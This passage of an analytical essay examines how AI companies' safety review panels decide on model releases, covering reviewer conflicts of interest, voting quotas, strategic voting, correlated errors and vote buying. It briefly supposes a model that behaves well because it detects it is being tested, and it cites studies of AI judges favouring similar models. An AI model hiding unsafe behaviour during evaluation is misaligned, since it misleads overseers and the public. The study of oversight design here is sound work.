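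The underlying agreement, which the companies made with the White House in September, doesn't specify who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points this out and gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter accreditation rules, but the criticism is correct.

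*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in the middle, where a separate organisation does the work but the audited company pays for it. At the top, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who also has an enforceable right of access.

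Access matters because a developer can use it as a reward. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. An academic who takes no money from a developer may still depend on its goodwill to do any research. In the voting model, this dependence is another source of t, which a list of payments would not show.

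Future employment is harder still to trace. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either move affected the report, but the moves show how readily people go from assessing these companies to working for them. A reviewer who hopes to do the same has a stake that a disclosure form is unlikely to capture.

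### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure gives outsiders some idea of s without changing it. A shareholder who accepts a 2 percent risk before disclosing the shares will probably accept the same risk afterwards, and a quota rule counts the approval in full either way. Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, for example by removing the reviewer or putting less trust in a 5–2 vote in which all five approvals came from shareholders.

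It also misses some interests. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the agency has paid less attention to these members' ties to advocacy groups partly funded by drug companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes disclosure and recusal as workable for financial conflicts between AI evaluators and developers, but political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain. An evaluator committed to accelerating or stopping AI might have a large s without any financial interest to declare.

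Recusal removes both a reviewer's vote and their expertise. It blocks the shareholder who approves at a risk of 1.5 percent, but it also excludes a shareholder who puts the risk at 0.5 percent and would have approved without any shares. The company has to judge whether counting the first shareholder's vote is worse than excluding the second. Having fewer voters can also change the effective quota.

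The FDA makes this judgement case by case. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, reviewed 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees between 2018 and 2025. Out of 496 invitations to members, there were 15 recusals and one waiver that let a member with a financial conflict take part. That member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, and the FDA took into account that this was less than 5 percent of the member's investments, excluding property. Comparing a holding with someone's wealth is a sensible way to estimate s, though it leaves out how much the person cares about the public.

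The agency has been less open about its general method. It withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement that Congress had required more than 13 years earlier. An AI company that decided privately which shareholders could vote would have the same problem, and it would also be judging conflicts over its own product.

Excluding every conflicted expert may not be realistic in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside a developer, calls a blanket ban on people with past links to frontier developers probably impractical and undesirable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding experts with conflicts could leave too few qualified auditors. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while others on the team may hold shares if they disclose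 them. That compromise suits a team whose leader controls the conclusions, but it fits a voting panel poorly because every reviewer's approval counts equally and a junior shareholder could cast the deciding vote.

If a reviewer sells their shares, that part of s falls to zero and the expert keeps the vote, so divestment avoids the choice between expertise and independence. An employee would still have a salary and the prospect of promotion, though, and new grants of shares could restore the conflict. A company could require outside reviewers to wait a year or two before accepting a job with it, which would reduce the value of any reward for a friendly vote.

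Selling personal holdings also leaves an institution's own stake in place. OpenAI's nonprofit, whose safety committee can halt a release, owns shares in the for-profit company worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee's members don't receive that money, but they may care about the charitable work it would fund. Their duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to exclude that concern, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether it does.

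### Changing who pays and checking the work

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee meets the second condition, but the reviewer may still hope to be hired again. If next year's contract is worth 10 to a reviewer, and approving raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, t is 0.1. In the earlier example, a t of 0.1 doubled the acceptable risk for a reviewer with a one-in-ten chance of being pivotal.

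Random assignment breaks this link. An AI version of the Gujarat system would need an outside body to keep a list of qualified reviewers, draw each panel from it at random, and pay the reviewers from a fund that all developers pay into. A developer could then neither choose a lenient reviewer nor drop a strict one. Reviewers would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw, because otherwise it could punish strict reviewers by cutting off their access.

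Under this arrangement, reviewers would have to learn a new developer's systems each time they moved, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts as a drawback of rotation. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A random draw also doesn't remove stakes that reviewers already have. If half the experts on the list own shares in a developer, its panels of seven will have an average of 3.5 shareholders.

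Flat pay, random assignment and spot checks are also much weaker separately than together. Duflo and colleagues argue that a higher fee without checks would let auditors pocket the money or pass some of it back to the client. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. And if the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to do the work. An AI company that adopted only the flat fee could therefore claim to have removed the conflict of interest while leaving most of it in place.

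Spot checks work best when someone can repeat the original measurement. In Gujarat, the engineers sampled the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Checkers could similarly rerun a fifth of the tests in a model's safety report, choosing them after the evaluators had submitted their results. This would deter evaluators from inventing results or leaving out bad ones, as long as the checkers used the same version of the model and had no stake of their own.

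A developer might also try to pass by withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by keeping information from them. For a release panel, this works only if such a finding counts towards holding the release.

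None of these checks measures a reviewer's p or s. A shareholder could run every test honestly, report the results accurately, conclude that the risk is 1.5 percent and still vote to approve. The checks protect only the evidence that the panel reads, so independence rules have to deal with the votes.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A company could instead try to reward good judgement directly by asking each reviewer for a probability of disaster and paying for accuracy. Suppose a reviewer reports a probability r. Let x be 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the company pay

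M[1 − (r − x)²],

where M is the largest possible payment. This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A reviewer who believes the probability is p expects to lose M(r − p)² by reporting r instead of p, so the most profitable report is the honest one, provided the reviewer cares only about this payment.

For rare disasters, the incentive to report truthfully is tiny. If M is $100,000, a reviewer who believes the risk is 2 percent but reports 1 percent expects to lose $10. Almost any shareholding would outweigh that. The company could raise M or use a formula that penalizes small errors more heavily, but it would still have to make the payment large compared with what the reviewer gains from release.

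A bigger problem is that the company can't score a forecast about a model it holds back. Nobody finds out whether the model would have caused a disaster, so an overcautious reviewer looks the same as one who prevented a catastrophe. If the company pays only for forecasts about released models, it gives reviewers a new reason to want release. It could pay a fixed sum when it holds a model back, but a reviewer would still compare that sum with the expected payment after release, so payment for the forecast could again influence the vote. Releasing some of these models at random would provide the missing outcomes, but it would expose the public to models that the panel considered too dangerous.

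Even released models provide little information about small risks. If every release carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of seeing none in 50 releases would be 61 percent. At 2 percent, it would still be 36 percent. A company could release models for decades without learning which of two reviewers judged the risk better. A disaster large enough to settle the question might also leave nobody able to pay.

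Forecasts about smaller events avoid much of this difficulty. Before a vote, each reviewer could estimate the chance that an outside team will get past the model's safeguards within two weeks, or that the model will score higher when a dangerous-capability test is repeated. The company could run these trials in a secure setting whether or not it later released the model, and pay reviewers according to the accuracy of their forecasts. This is closer to what worked in Gujarat, where auditors earned more for matching a second measurement. The forecasts would also show over time which reviewers understand the models, although a reviewer who predicted every trial correctly could still vote for a release they believed to be too risky.

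## Reviewers who share a goal but hold different evidence

Suppose a company removed every private stake, so that all seven reviewers wanted a model released if it was safe and withheld if it was not. They could still disagree, because each would have seen different evidence and any of it could be misleading. The vote would then combine their evidence, and even reviewers who share the same goal can have a reason to vote against their own evidence.

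### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet studied votes of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. The chance that a majority vote is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

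If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time, a majority of seven 97 percent, and a majority of twenty-one 99.9 percent. The gain is smaller for weaker reviewers: if each is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of seven is right 61 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of seven is right less often than a single reviewer, at 29 percent.

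Condorcet's result treats both kinds of mistake alike, but releasing a dangerous model is probably much worse than holding back a safe one. It also assumes that people vote according to their evidence. But in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found that it can be irrational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all the voters want the same thing.

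### Why a reviewer might vote against the evidence

For example, a panel of seven might assess a model that is as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing. Each reviewer runs a separate set of tests, which gives either a clear result or a warning. Safe models get a clear result 80 percent of the time, and unsafe models get a warning 80 percent of the time. The reviewers agree that wrongly releasing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly holding one, so release is worthwhile only if they are more than 90 percent confident that the model is safe.

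Each clear result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, and each warning divides them by four. A reviewer who has seen only their own warning therefore puts the odds at 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance that the model is safe.

Now suppose that release requires all seven approvals and that the other six reviewers vote according to their evidence. The vote of the reviewer who saw a warning changes the outcome only if the other six all approve, which means all six saw clear results. Six clear results and one warning give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9 percent chance, that the model is safe. The reviewer wants release in that case, so the best vote is to approve despite the warning.

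The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a voter who reasons this way relies on the others voting sincerely. If everyone reasoned this way, the votes would provide no evidence, and the reasoning would no longer make sense. A stable pattern of voting therefore has to lie somewhere between everyone voting sincerely and everyone reasoning this way.

### How this fits with non-manipulability

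A reviewer can gain by hiding a warning even though a quota of seven is non-manipulable. The definition of non-manipulability assumes that each reviewer ranks outcomes by a preference P that stays the same whatever the others report. Economists call this assumption private values. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) note in *Voting with interdependent values* that the strategy-proofness of choosing the median voter's favourite depends on it. Reviewers who share a goal but hold different evidence violate it, because what each one wants depends on what the others know.

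The theorem still holds for a reviewer who knows all seven test results, because that reviewer has a settled preference and can do no better than report it. But a reviewer who knows only their own results must cast one vote to cover every combination of results the others might have. They may want to hold the model based on their own tests, yet want to release it if all six others approved, and they can express only one of these views on the ballot. A quota rule gives reviewers no reason to lie about a fixed preference, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes reveal their evidence.

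### How unanimity can let dangerous models through

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) works out the stable pattern for juries that must be unanimous to convict. On the release panel, a reviewer with a clear result always approves. A reviewer with a warning approves with some probability w, at which approving and objecting are equally good for that reviewer.

To find w, start with the chance that any one reviewer approves. It is 0.8 + 0.2w if the model is safe and 0.2 + 0.8w if it is unsafe. A reviewer with a warning is indifferent when the odds of safety, given the warning and six approvals, are exactly 9 to 1, which corresponds to 90 percent confidence:

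(0.2 / 0.8) × [(0.8 + 0.2w) / (0.2 + 0.8w)]⁶ = 9.

The expression in square brackets must therefore equal the sixth root of 36, about 1.817. Solving for w gives 0.348, so a reviewer who saw a warning approves about 35 percent of the time. Reviewers who saw warnings would want to approve if this rate were lower, because six approvals would then be more convincing, and would want to object if it were higher.

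Each reviewer now approves a safe model with probability 0.870 and an unsafe one with probability 0.479. Raising each figure to the seventh power gives the chance of seven approvals, so a safe model passes 38 percent of the time and an unsafe one about 0.6 percent of the time.

If everyone voted according to their own evidence, a safe model would pass 21 percent of the time and an unsafe one about 0.001 percent of the time. Strategic voting makes an unsafe model about 450 times as likely to be released. It is still better by the reviewers' own standard, because they think the extra safe releases are worth the added risk. It partly corrects a rule that is too strict for the evidence they have.

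Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem. As a unanimous panel grows, reviewers with warnings approve more often, because so many approvals from others would outweigh one warning. In this example, the chance of passing an unsafe model approaches 0.8 percent, while the chance of passing a safe one falls towards 30 percent.

### Why five is the right quota for this panel

Suppose the quota is k and the others vote their evidence. A pivotal reviewer with a warning then knows of k − 1 clear results and, counting their own, 8 − k warnings. One with a clear result knows of k clear results and 7 − k warnings. For both to vote their evidence, the first must want to hold the model and the second must want to release it:

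4^(2k − 9) ≤ 9 ≤ 4^(2k − 7).

When k is 5, the outer terms are 4 and 64, so the condition holds. When k is 4, the right-hand term is only 4, so even a reviewer with a clear result would want to object. When k is 6, the left-hand term is 64, so even a reviewer with a warning would want to approve. Voting one's evidence is therefore an equilibrium only when the quota is five. The release rates below assume that all seven reviewers vote this way.

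| Quota | Chance of safety for a pivotal reviewer with a warning | Chance of safety for a pivotal reviewer with a clear result | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 3.3% | 97% |
| 5 | 80% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 85% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 0.04% | 58% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.001% | 21% |

A quota of five releases slightly fewer unsafe models than unanimity with strategic reviewers (0.47 percent against 0.58 percent) and more than twice as many safe ones.

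The right quota depends on how much confidence the company requires. Five is right for any requirement between 80 and 98.5 percent. If a disaster would do 99 times as much harm as a successful release would do good, the company would require 99 percent confidence and need a quota of six.

The quota also shouldn't grow in proportion to the panel. Release at 90 percent confidence requires at least two more clear results than warnings, since a lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1. On a panel with an odd number of reviewers, the lead is always odd, so the required lead is three. That means five approvals out of seven but only twelve out of twenty-one. The larger panel would release 99.6 percent of safe models and 0.02 percent of unsafe ones. A company that kept the five-sevenths proportion would require fifteen approvals and needlessly hold back many safe models.

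A company may not know whether its reviewers vote strategically or simply report what they saw. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) show in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that the best quota is the same for strategic voters, naive voters and any mixture of the two, so the company can set the best quota without knowing. Their proof assumes that each person's evidence points one way or the other. The result can fail when people hold their views with different degrees of certainty, as safety reviewers surely do.

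### When some reviewers are more accurate

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mainly study committees whose members differ in accuracy. The best possible rule for such a committee weights each vote according to how informative that member's evidence is. If a reviewer is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models, the weight is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right. Compared with a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, one who is right 90 percent of the time deserves about 1.6 times the weight, one who is right two-thirds of the time deserves half, and one who only guesses deserves none.

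Under an anonymous rule, the less accurate reviewers may therefore do best to ignore their own evidence. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, two committee members are each right two-thirds of the time and the third is always right. If all three vote according to their evidence, the majority is right eight times in nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the third member decides, so the committee is always right.

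This gives a formula for setting unequal weights, but a company would need to know how accurate its reviewers are. Few reviewers will have judged enough models with known outcomes for anyone to estimate that. If weaker reviewers can abstain to defer to better-informed colleagues, equal votes can sometimes work as well as weighted ones, particularly when the weaker reviewers' proper weight is about half that of the others.

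### What people do in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested these predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Their subjects decided in groups of three or six, and each saw a private clue that was right 70 percent of the time. When conviction required a unanimous vote and there was no discussion, subjects often voted for the equivalent of conviction after seeing evidence of innocence. The theory predicted they would do this 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent in groups of six. The observed rates were a little over a third and a little under half.

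People therefore responded to the rule roughly as the theory describes, but groups of six adjusted less than it predicts. This matters for safety because a group of six would convict an innocent defendant 19 percent of the time if its members adjusted at the predicted rate, but only 7 percent of the time at about the observed rate.

Esponda and Vespa's subjects, by contrast, mostly struggled to work out what being pivotal implied about the facts. Real reviewers may also dislike signing an approval that contradicts their own test results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a small wish to be sincere can outweigh the strategic motive when a vote is unlikely to be decisive. On the seven-member panel under unanimity, a reviewer who approves despite a warning changes the outcome about 5 percent of the time if the others vote their evidence. The expected benefit is about a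 twentieth of the loss from wrongly holding one safe model, so a modest reluctance to approve against the evidence would keep the reviewer sincere.

### Talking before the vote

The simplest reply to the problem is that reviewers can tell each other what they found. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a non-binding straw poll before the vote in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model. If all the jurors would make the same decision given the same evidence, nobody gains by lying in the poll, because a lie could only lead the group away from the verdict everyone wants.

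On the release panel, a truthful straw poll would reveal all seven test results. Everyone would then approve the model if at least five results were clear and object otherwise. The company would release 85 percent of safe models and 0.5 percent of unsafe ones whether its formal quota was four, five or seven.

Coughlan also showed that sincere voting can be an equilibrium without discussion if a split jury leads to a mistrial. An AI company could copy this by releasing a model if all seven reviewers approve, rejecting it if all seven object, and ordering more tests otherwise. A reviewer's vote would then affect the outcome both when the other six all approved and when they all objected, so approving despite a warning could prevent a justified rejection. In both of Coughlan's versions, unanimity produced fewer errors than any other rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded.

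In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any kind of discussion, including private conversations and several rounds of talk. They prove that every quota except the two extremes, one vote and unanimity, allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In the proof, the group settles the decision in discussion and everyone then votes for it. Under an intermediate quota, one person voting differently would not change the result. At the extremes, one person can change it, so some of these agreements are no longer equilibria and fewer outcomes are possible.

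A company's choice of quota could still matter in practice. The same outcomes are possible under a quota of four as under a quota of six, but a panel might settle on different ones. The result means, however, that a company can learn little about the strength of the evidence from a vote that reviewers cast together after a discussion. A 7–0 vote could follow either seven clear results or five clear results and two warnings. To tell these cases apart, the company should record each reviewer's findings before the discussion starts.

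Guarnaschelli and colleagues also included straw polls in their experiment. According to Gerardi and Yariv, subjects revealed much of their private information in these polls, but less than Coughlan's theory predicts. Gerardi and Yariv also mention an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups took about as long to decide under unanimity as under majority rule, which suggests that a higher quota need not slow a panel down.

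### Why different aims make discussion less honest

Reviewers with no private stakes can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) uses a jury of three to show how such a disagreement affects discussion. In an equivalent release panel, cautious reviewers might want release only if all three test results are clear, while keen reviewers want it if at least one is clear.

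On a panel that requires unanimity for release, a keen reviewer who saw a warning can report a clear result without risk. Admitting to the warning would make any cautious colleague object. The false report could change the outcome only if the other two reviewers had both reported clear results, and in that case the keen reviewer wants release despite the warning. If the others' results turned out to be bad, the keen reviewer could still object to the model and block its release.

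Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. If both colleagues are also keen and both saw warnings, a false claim of a clear result would persuade them to release a model that nobody on the panel would want to release given all the evidence. Whether the lie is worth the risk depends on how likely the colleagues are to be cautious. Austen-Smith and Feddersen derive a condition for keen reviewers to be honest, and cautious reviewers face its mirror image. If evidence is right 80 percent of the time, both conditions hold, and honesty is an equilibrium, when each colleague has between a 36 and a 64 percent chance of being cautious. Outside that range, one type expects to be outnumbered and has a reason to lie. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) similarly concludes that honest discussion requires people of every type to be optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences.

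Unanimity is the worst rule for getting members to share evidence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that it allows full sharing only if everyone knows that all members would always agree given the same evidence. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Coughlan's defence of unanimity therefore applies to a panel that has agreed in advance on how much risk to accept, but is much weaker for other panels.

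Austen-Smith and Feddersen also warn against requiring people to reveal their biases before they speak, because honest discussion under majority rule depends on reviewers not knowing who is keen and who is cautious. But outsiders need to know about reviewers' shareholdings to judge a vote. A company could give the register of interests to the body that selects the panel and publish it after the decision, though colleagues at a small company would probably know one another's leanings anyway.

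The problem is less severe under some other assumptions about evidence. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) change the usual model to account for how consistent different pieces of information are. They find that it is often an equilibrium for members to share all their information and then vote sincerely, even when they might still disagree after sharing it.

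Giving each piece of evidence to at least three reviewers would also help. Meirowitz (2005) found that when fewer than three people observe some piece of relevant information, and people's types are not closely correlated, no procedure can fully combine their evidence and preferences without payments. If three reviewers read the same test report, two honest accounts of it can expose a false one. Seven reviewers could divide up seven test reports so that each reviewer reads three and each report has three readers.

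### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The error rates above hold only if the seven sets of tests fail independently. Secret voting can't ensure this, because people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, methods and working conditions as common causes of error. For example, a model that behaves well because it detects a test could mislead all seven reviewers on a release panel.

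Suppose that 10 percent of unsafe models fool the testing methods, so that each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of seeing no warning, compared with 13.3 percent for the other unsafe models. Averaged over all unsafe models, each reviewer still gets a warning 80 percent of the time, as before. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors on unsafe models is only 0.25. But with a quota of five, the panel releases 8.6 percent of unsafe models, about 18 times as many as when the errors were independent.

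Raising the quota has limited benefit. If reviewers vote according to their evidence, a quota of seven would still release 2.1 percent of unsafe models. Even seven clear results would leave a 9 percent chance that the model was unsafe, so this panel could never give a company 99 percent confidence that a model is safe. Adding reviewers makes the outcome slightly worse. A panel of twenty-one with a quota of twelve would release almost every model that fools the tests, or about 10 percent of all unsafe models.

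A modern version of Condorcet's theorem includes this limit by allowing reviewers to share misleading circumstances, as long as they face helpful ones more often. Larger groups still do better on average, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their accuracy approaches only the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. In the example above, a majority vote's accuracy on unsafe models approaches 90 percent as the panel grows.

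A company might give some seats to AI models, which can read every test log at little cost, but their errors tend to coincide. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and neither study tested release decisions. Still, a company shouldn't count seven AI judges as seven independent reviewers without measuring how often they fail together.

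Discussion can spread knowledge that only one reviewer has, but it can't correct an error that every reviewer shares. Varied test methods, outside laboratories and reviewers from different fields would reduce shared errors more than extra reviewers who read the same report. A reviewer with a less accurate but separate method may even help more than another expert in the usual one.

Suspiciously complete agreement among reviewers can result from capture rather than shared evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a captured panel is hardest to tell from an honest one when both are unanimous.

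### When one approval is enough

When several parties each hold a copy of the same model and can publish it, they are in effect voting on its release with a quota of one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem with this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, whoever takes it will tend to be the person who most overestimates its benefits.

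Suppose seven parties each test an unsafe model, with the same accuracy as before and independent errors, and each releases it if its own test finds it safe. Each party makes this mistake only 20 percent of the time, but one mistake is enough to release the model, so the chance of release is 79 percent. Adding parties raises that chance, even if they are all careful and well-intentioned.

A party's decision to publish matters only if the other six decide against it, so each should reason as if it were pivotal and ask whether publishing would be right given that everyone else had declined. If the required confidence is 90 percent, nobody should publish alone, since one clear result on its own gives only 80 percent confidence. If the requirement were 70 percent, parties that ignored their colleagues would publish after any clear result. In the equilibrium where they take their colleagues' decisions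 into account, parties with clear results publish only about 14 percent of the time. This lowers the chance of releasing an unsafe model from 79 to 18 percent, but it also lowers the chance of releasing a safe one from nearly 100 to 56 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by sharing their evidence or by acting only if a majority would agree. A formal quota enforces this deference more reliably, because it doesn't depend on the most optimistic party showing restraint.

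A quota of seven has the opposite problem, since one mistaken warning can hold back a safe model. If every reviewer votes according to their own evidence, this happens to 79 percent of safe models. But holding back a safe model is easier to reverse than a release.

A quota within one company also doesn't restrict what other companies release. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each has its own panel of seven with a quota of five and independent evidence. Each panel would release its model 0.5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one would do so is 1.9 percent. The public would in effect face a quota of one among the four companies, since any one of them could release a dangerous model on its own.

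## Coalitions, payments and control of the panel

Under a quota rule, a reviewer acting alone has no reason to misreport a preference. But reviewers can agree on their reports in advance or trade favours, and an outsider can pay several of them or choose who sits on the panel.

### When several reviewers misreport together

In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) distinguish several ways a rule can resist manipulation by a group. The weakest, weak group strategy-proofness, requires that no group can change its reports so that every member gets an outcome they prefer.

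With two outcomes, any rule that prevents a single reviewer from gaining by misreporting also prevents a group from misreporting so that every member gains. Everyone who gains from a change must want the same outcome, so suppose a group of reviewers all want release, but truthful reports lead to hold. Let them switch to false reports one at a time. If the plan works, one of those switches must turn hold into release. The reviewer who made that switch gained by misreporting while everyone else's reports stayed fixed, which the rule prevents.

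Barberà and colleagues proved the general result in a companion paper, *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, and it also holds for rules with three possible outcomes. Basile and colleagues point out that it can fail with infinitely many voters, but release panels are finite. So on a panel of seven with a quota of five, four reviewers who want release can't get it by misreporting their views together.

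### Free favours

Reviewers who are one approval short of releasing a model can succeed if an indifferent reviewer is willing to help. Suppose four reviewers approve, two object and one is indifferent and abstains, so the model is held. If the indifferent reviewer approves as a favour to the four, the company releases the model. The four gain and the fifth loses nothing.

Strong group strategy-proofness excludes such favours by requiring that no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. Barberà and colleagues show that with three or more voters, only veto rules meet this standard. They credit Vikram Manjunath with the result for the case where voters consider just two options. De Simone and Rao (2024) give a more direct proof in *Two-Valued Strongly Group Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*.

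Under an anonymous rule, an indifferent reviewer must not be able to change the outcome when at least one reviewer approves and at least one objects, because any change would help one side. Every possible split vote can be reached from one approval, one objection and five abstentions by having abstainers take sides one at a time. None of these steps can change the outcome, so all split votes must have the same outcome. If at least one reviewer approves and nobody objects, the outcome must be release, since otherwise the whole panel could arrange a release that pleased someone and hurt nobody. By the same reasoning, the outcome must be a hold if someone objects and nobody approves.

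That leaves four rules. Either one approval is always enough for release or one objection is always enough for a hold, and in each case the company can choose either outcome as the default if every reviewer abstains. Requiring all seven to approve doesn't qualify, because if six approve and one is indifferent, the indifferent reviewer can turn a hold into a release without being worse off.

A company that wants a quota of five has to accept that favours are possible. Favours alone may not matter much, because few reviewers are likely to be exactly indifferent about a dangerous model. Payments are a greater concern, since a small one is enough to get a nearly indifferent reviewer to cooperate.

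### Buying votes

The theorem compares only outcomes, so it does not cover payments for votes. A developer can buy a release by buying k approvals, and a competitor can buy a hold by buying n − k + 1 objections. On the panel of seven, a quota of five means buying five approvals or three objections, while a quota of seven means buying seven approvals or one objection. Raising the quota therefore makes it harder for a developer to buy a release but easier for a competitor to buy a hold. Either buyer needs to buy fewer votes if some reviewers already agree with them.

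Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost, even with several members to pay, by rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes. A 2004 version of the article gives the example of a developer who wants to build on land that three neighbours own together. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote proves decisive.

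The same offer works on a release panel. Suppose all seven reviewers want to hold a model, and each would regard its release as a loss of $100,000. The buyer promises each reviewer $1 for approving, and another $100,000 if the approval is pivotal. With a quota of five, each reviewer faces these results:

| Approvals among the other six | Result of objecting | Result of approving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | $0 | $1 |
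| 4 | $0 | −$100,000 + $100,000 + $1 = $1 |
| 5 or 6 | −$100,000 | −$99,999 |

Approving leaves a reviewer at least $1 better off in every row, so all seven approve. With all seven approving, no single vote is pivotal, and the buyer never pays the $100,000. The release costs the buyer $7 and leaves each reviewer $99,999 worse off.

In this case a panel is far easier to corrupt than a single reviewer. A buyer who expected to gain only $10,000 from the release would still make the offer, although the reviewers would lose almost $700,000 between them. If one reviewer with the same preferences decided alone, that buyer would have to pay at least $100,000 and would give up.

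The trick works under every quota for release except unanimity. If all seven must approve, each reviewer is pivotal when the other six approve, so the buyer has to pay all seven the full compensation, a total of just over $700,000. But under unanimity someone can buy a hold for $2 by making the corresponding offer to two reviewers who want release. Both object, and neither objection is pivotal because the other is enough to block release.

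### How realistic the cheap offer is

For Dal Bó's result to hold, the buyer must see how everyone voted, and the reviewers must care only about the outcome and the money and believe the buyer will pay. They can talk to one another but must be unable to sign enforceable agreements. A mere promise to refuse the buyer's offer would fail because each reviewer would still gain $1 by breaking it.

Changing these assumptions raises the price. Suppose signing a false approval damages a reviewer's self-respect and reputation by an amount the reviewer values at $5,000, whatever the outcome. The buyer then has to pay slightly more than $5,000 to each of six reviewers, one more than the quota so that nobody is pivotal, for a total of just over $30,000. A rule that took away the job and professional licence of any reviewer who accepted a payment would raise the price further. A second buyer on the other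 side would also raise it, although Dal Bó notes that cheap capture can survive if entering the contest costs even a little.

As indirect evidence, Dal Bó points to the Tullock paradox, in which interest groups seem to get favours worth far more than they spend on influence. In one set of American figures, the ratio averaged around 10,000 to one. Pivotal offers could explain part of this gap, but the figures don't show that anyone made such offers, and spending on influence is only one of many reasons a group might receive public money.

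A company could get a similar effect without a written contract by building a reputation for rewarding reviewers whose votes secured approval in a close decision. Reviewers who expected a comfortable majority would then see little harm in approving, and those who feared being decisive would expect a reward for casting the deciding vote.

### Buying more votes than necessary

A buyer who can't pay extra for pivotal votes can still exploit the fact that most votes aren't pivotal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff study a buyer who offers a flat payment for each favourable vote in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (2024). Each member dislikes the proposal, and only that member knows how much. Members accept the payment if it exceeds the harm the proposal would do them multiplied by the chance that their vote is pivotal.

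In their example, a proposal needs two votes out of three, and the harm to each member is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who bribes only two members must pay each of them 1 to be certain of winning, a total of 2, because both votes are needed and either member might suffer the greatest possible harm. If the buyer bribes all three, a member's vote decides the outcome only when exactly one of the other two accepts. When members accept if their harm is below v, this happens with probability 2v(1 − v), so a member whose harm is exactly v expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by accepting. This loss is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. A payment just above 8/27 therefore persuades all three, and the total falls from 2 to about 0.89.

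The same calculation gives these costs for a panel of seven:

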